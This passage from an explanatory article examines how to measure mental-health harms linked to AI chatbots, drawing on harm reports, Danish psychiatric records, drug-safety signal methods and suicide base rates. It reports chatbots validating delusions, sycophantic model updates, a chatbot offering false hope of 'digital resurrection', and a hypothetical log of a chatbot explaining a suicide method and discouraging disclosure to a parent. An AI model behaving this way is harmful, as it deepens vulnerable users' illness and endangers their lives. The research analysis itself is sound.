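Relatives and partners more often reported what they could see at home, such as withdrawal and quarrels, while users more often reported what happened in the chat, which the people around them may never have read. Twenty users said the chatbot had encouraged harm, compared with one person writing about somebody else.

Loss of insight explains part of the gap. In psychiatry, insight means recognising that an experience is a symptom of illness, and people often lose it during an acute delusion. If Mara, the invented bookkeeper, had filled in the form in her third week, she might have complained that the company was censoring the messages in her invoices, while her sister would have written that Mara had stopped sleeping and believed in messages that weren't there.

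Insight also affects whether people report their own cases. Suppose 1,000 people have delusions linked to a chatbot and 800 of them lack insight. If 10% of those with insight and 1% of those without it report themselves, the form receives 20 and 8 reports respectively, so 29% of first-hand reports describe someone without insight. If relatives report 3% of each group, 80% of second-hand reports describe someone without insight.

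Morrin and colleagues also suggest that second-hand reports may describe more severe cases. But the rates of hospital admission were nearly equal, as were the rates of involuntary admission (8.4% and 8.9%), which counts against severity as the main explanation.

Differences between the forms may matter more, since the second-hand form asked directly whether the person had become isolated and whether they had called the AI conscious. Relatives can also be wrong. A husband might call his wife's attachment to an AI delusional when she would call it a comfort in a bad marriage.

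### What is lost without the transcripts

The reports cannot show how often chatbots validated delusions. The raters found no clear validation in half of the 102 reports with delusions, but the writers may have forgotten it, never seen it or not thought it worth mentioning. Only three of the 185 reports mentioned the chatbot challenging a belief, but people describing how a chatbot harmed them have little reason to recall the times it disagreed.

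A case from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), shows what a transcript can add to a harm report. After several days with little sleep, a woman came to believe that her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself. Such a report might have recorded only that ChatGPT encouraged her. According to UCSF (2026), the log shows that ChatGPT told her a "full consciousness download" of him was impossible, but also that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". It wrote this after she urged it to use "magical realism energy" to unlock her brother.

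The log therefore contains a warning, a false encouragement and the prompting that came before it. It still doesn't establish the cause, since she was also taking a prescribed stimulant and was prone to magical thinking. Akanksha Dadlani, a Stanford psychiatrist who was not involved in the case, said in Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that a retrospective report can establish only correlation.

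### Searching psychiatric notes in Denmark

Researchers who search medical records don't have to wait for patients to come forward. Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the notes of the public psychiatric service in the Central Denmark Region, which covers about 1.4 million residents. According to Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, the search covered more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients treated between September 2022 and June 2025.

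The researchers searched for the words "chatbot" and "ChatGPT" and for 20 common misspellings they got from ChatGPT, such as "ChatGBT". They found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two researchers read these notes independently, discussed their disagreements, and concluded that chatbot use might have had harmful consequences for 38 patients.

Worsened delusions were the most common problem, with 11 cases. In six cases the chatbot seemed to have worsened suicidal thoughts, or the patient had asked it about methods of self-injury. Five patients used chatbots to count calories in ways that worsened an eating disorder. In a few other cases the notes described worse mania, or compulsive chatbot use by patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

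The notes also described 32 patients who had used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as learning about their symptoms, looking for informal talk therapy or easing loneliness. Another 20 had used them for practical tasks. A form that covered only harm would have missed nearly all of these uses.

### Why 38 patients is neither a rate nor a minimum

The Danish figure of 0.07% (38 out of 54,000) is not comparable with OpenAI's identical estimate of the share of users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It covers several kinds of harm among psychiatric patients over almost three years, while OpenAI's covers signs of illness among ChatGPT users in one week. Bergson and colleagues make a similar comparison when they write that their 0.013% of patients at an American medical centre "converges with" OpenAI's figures.

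The Danish figure isn't a rate for the region either, because most residents never see a psychiatrist. It also isn't a rate for patients who use chatbots, because nobody knows how many of the 54,000 did. Even 38 out of 126, or 30%, would be misleading, because a psychiatrist is more likely to record that a chatbot agreed with a patient's belief about being under surveillance than that it suggested a recipe.

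Østergaard says in Aarhus University's *New research* that the study found only "the tip of the iceberg". It probably did miss many relevant conversations, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and the search would not have found a note that mentioned only Replika or Gemini. The number of notes describing possible harm rose over time, but Østergaard attributes part of the rise to growing awareness among staff.

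Even if the search missed some cases, 38 is a minimum only if chatbots harmed all 38 patients. The researchers acknowledge that they can't show this, and some patients might have deteriorated just as much without a chatbot. If chatbots harmed 10 of the 38 patients and another 15 whom the search missed, the true number would be 25. If the search missed 500 harmed patients instead of 15, the true number would be 510.

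Bergson and colleagues compared their 28 cases with 17 patients with psychosis whose chatbot use was neutral, such as looking up recipes. Seventeen of the 28 cases (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, versus 3 of the 17 neutral users (18%).

This may mean people are more vulnerable early in the illness. But staff may also ask a new patient more questions about what led to the episode, and so record harmful chatbot use more often at a first visit. The researchers list uneven recording as a limitation. They recommend routinely asking about AI use, which would reduce the problem.

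### Signals, as in drug safety

Medicine has long collected reports of this kind. Doctors and patients can tell a regulator, such as the FDA, about a suspected drug reaction without proving that the drug caused it. The regulator then looks for signals, which are patterns that suggest a new risk and justify an investigation. Morrin and colleagues describe their own findings as "preliminary signal detection" and say that these findings show neither prevalence nor cause.

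One common method compares reports with other reports:

Reporting ratio = share of reports on this drug that mention the reaction ÷ share of reports on other drugs that mention it

Suppose that 30 of 300 reports on a new sleeping pill mention hallucinations, compared with 1,000 of 100,000 reports on other drugs. The shares are 10% and 1%, a ratio of 10, so the regulator should investigate. But the regulator still doesn't know how many patients hallucinate. If 300,000 people took the pill, the rate was 0.1% if one case in ten led to a report, and 1% if one case in a hundred did.

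The same uncertainty applies to the 102 reports of delusions, but on a far larger scale. Nobody knows what share of cases reached the Human Line Project. The reports would represent about 1,000 people if one case in ten did, and about a million if one in 10,000 did.

Chatbot reports also lack the large database that makes the ratio useful. ChatGPT appeared in 126 of the 185 reports, which may only reflect its popularity. Character.AI appeared in 15 and Claude in seven, too few to compare products reliably. A shared register with one form for all chatbots would help, particularly if it recorded the model version, the hours of use and whether memory was on. Such details matter more in chatbot reports than in drug reports, because a company can change a chatbot overnight and its replies depend on what the user writes.

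Among the 86 reports that gave a date, most placed the start of the harm between April and September 2025. In April, ChatGPT gained memory across chats, and OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic. The update might have caused a wave of harm. But people made these reports from August 2025 onwards, soon after the first prominent news stories, and they may be more likely to report a recent episode than an old one. Transcripts with model names and dates would help to separate these explanations.

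### How many deaths to expect by coincidence

If ChatGPT had no effect on suicide, the number of its users who die by suicide each year would be roughly the number of users multiplied by the suicide rate. The World Health Organization estimates that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or roughly 9 per 100,000. Morrin and colleagues cite 900 million weekly users, which gives about 81,000 deaths a year. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* reports that weekly users had passed 1.2 billion by December 2026.

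| Weekly users | Suicides per 100,000 people a year | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 900 million | 9 | 81,000 |
| 1.2 billion | 9 | 108,000 |
| 1.2 billion | 6 | 72,000 |
| 1.2 billion | 14 (about the US rate) | 168,000 |

The calculation assumes that the number of users stays level for a year and that each user counted is a different person, although some people have two accounts. It counts deaths among people who had used ChatGPT in the previous week, so it doesn't assume that the same people use it all year.

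The largest assumption is that these users die by suicide at the same rate as the world's population. They may not, since they differ from it in age, sex, country and health. Young children, who very rarely die by suicide, are mostly absent from this group, which would raise the rate. People in the deepest despair may have stopped using their phones, which would lower it.

At the middle estimate, 108,000 users a year would die by suicide, or nearly 300 a day. If one in ten of them had told ChatGPT about their suicidal thoughts (an invented share), about 10,800 families a year could find such a conversation. The four suicides in the harm reports and the deaths described in court are far fewer, so their number can't show that chatbots have raised the suicide rate.

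The same calculation can't show that chatbots are harmless. If they raised users' suicide rate by 1%, they would cause 1,080 extra deaths a year. Nobody could detect that increase in the total, because changing the assumed rate from 9 to 9.1 per 100,000 adds 1,200 deaths. Chatbots could also prevent some deaths and contribute to others. If they prevented 2,000 and caused 1,000, the total would fall despite the deaths they caused.

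The chance that a chatbot contributed to a particular death depends on the evidence in that case. If chatbots raised the average risk by 1%, about one in 101 deaths among users would be an extra death. But the chance could be much higher than that if the log shows the chatbot explaining a method and discouraging the user from telling a parent. In another log, the user might have mentioned a plan once, received a helpline number and never returned to the subject. Both deaths would count equally among the 108,000.

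Delusions can also coincide with chatbot use by chance. If about 25 people in 100,000 develop a first psychosis each year, which is within the range studies usually find, then 300,000 of 1.2 billion users would do so even if chatbots had no effect. Many would probably write to a chatbot about their new beliefs.

### Joining transcripts to health records

To find out whether chatbots add to these numbers, researchers need to link what people wrote to what happened to them afterwards, which is called outcome linkage. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin and colleagues propose that clinicians file a brief report whenever they suspect a chatbot played a part in an episode, and invite the patient to donate transcripts.

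They also want researchers to measure how people feel straight after a chat, including how certain they are of a belief, whether they would consider evidence against it, how agitated they are and how strongly they want to continue. Researchers could then check how those people slept that night. Volunteers from the same pool could join supervised, low-risk experiments that compare, for example, a more sycophantic chatbot with a less sycophantic one.

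Mara's pharmacy record might show that she last collected her tablets in early February, weeks before her first message about the invoices. That would weaken the theory that the chatbot persuaded her to stop taking them, but the chatbot might still have made the episode longer or worse.

UCSF has begun a similar study, which it planned with Stanford. Karthik Sarma, the psychiatry resident leading it, says in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* that the team is inviting patients at the university's psychiatric clinics to share their chat logs, which it will compare with what it knows about their mental health. He thinks it is possible but unlikely that a chatbot could trigger psychosis in someone with no underlying vulnerability.

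Sarma points out that heavy chatbot use may be a symptom. One of his patients takes a lot of showers when becoming manic, but the showers don't cause the mania. The team hopes to find markers in the logs that could predict a crisis. Such a marker could be useful even if chatbots cause no harm, just as that patient's family could watch for frequent showers. So even a marker that predicts a crisis well isn't evidence that the chat caused it.

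### The comparison group

If clinicians report only suspected cases of chatbot harm, the linked data will lack a comparison group, as the 19 logs in the Stanford study did. Researchers should therefore invite every patient at a clinic to take part, whether or not anyone suspects that a chatbot harmed them.

They would then need two comparisons. Comparing patients who relapsed with equally heavy users who stayed well could show which kinds of conversation tend to come before a relapse. Comparing patients who use chatbots with patients who don't could show whether users relapse more often. In both comparisons, the groups should have similar diagnoses, treatment, drug use and earlier admissions.

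A study of psychiatric patients would need far fewer participants than a study of rare crises among ordinary users. If 20% of patients who don't use chatbots were hospitalized within a year, compared with 30% of those who do, researchers would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. However, the result would apply only to people who were already ill.

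Reverse causation would remain a problem. People in the early stages of mania sleep less and may write more, so their chatbot use would rise before an admission even if it did no harm. Researchers could reduce the problem by dating the first symptoms from clinic notes and counting only the chats before then, though some cases would stay uncertain. Shah and Morrin had both chat extracts and a clinical record for their patient with drug-induced psychosis, and they report a clinical judgement that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause.

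### The privacy cost of linkage

To link chat logs to hospital records, someone has to know which log and which record belong to the same person. Morrin and colleagues recommend collecting as little data as possible, keeping identifiers separate, anonymising the data and using secure research environments with strict access controls. For instance, an office with no access to the text could hold the list matching names to codes, while researchers see only the text and codes.

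This design makes full anonymity difficult. If researchers want to add next year's admissions to a patient's file, somebody must keep the list linking codes to patients, and European law will still treat the file as personal data. The combined file is also easier to trace to a person than either part alone, since an admission date can confirm a clue in the chat. A leak would expose the patient's diagnosis along with anything they had told the chatbot about their marriage, debts or doctor.

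Patients may also find it hard to refuse a request from the clinic that treats them, especially if the clinic can detain them. A log might mention illegal drugs or skipped medication, and the patient might fear that the treating team will act on it. Someone outside that team should ask for the logs, and the consent form should say whether clinicians will ever see them. The form should also state the exception for immediate danger.

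Some patients will be too ill to agree to donate their chats, and others will refuse. A clinic already holds records for everyone it treats, so with an ethics committee's approval it could compare the admission rates of patients who donated with those of patients who didn't.
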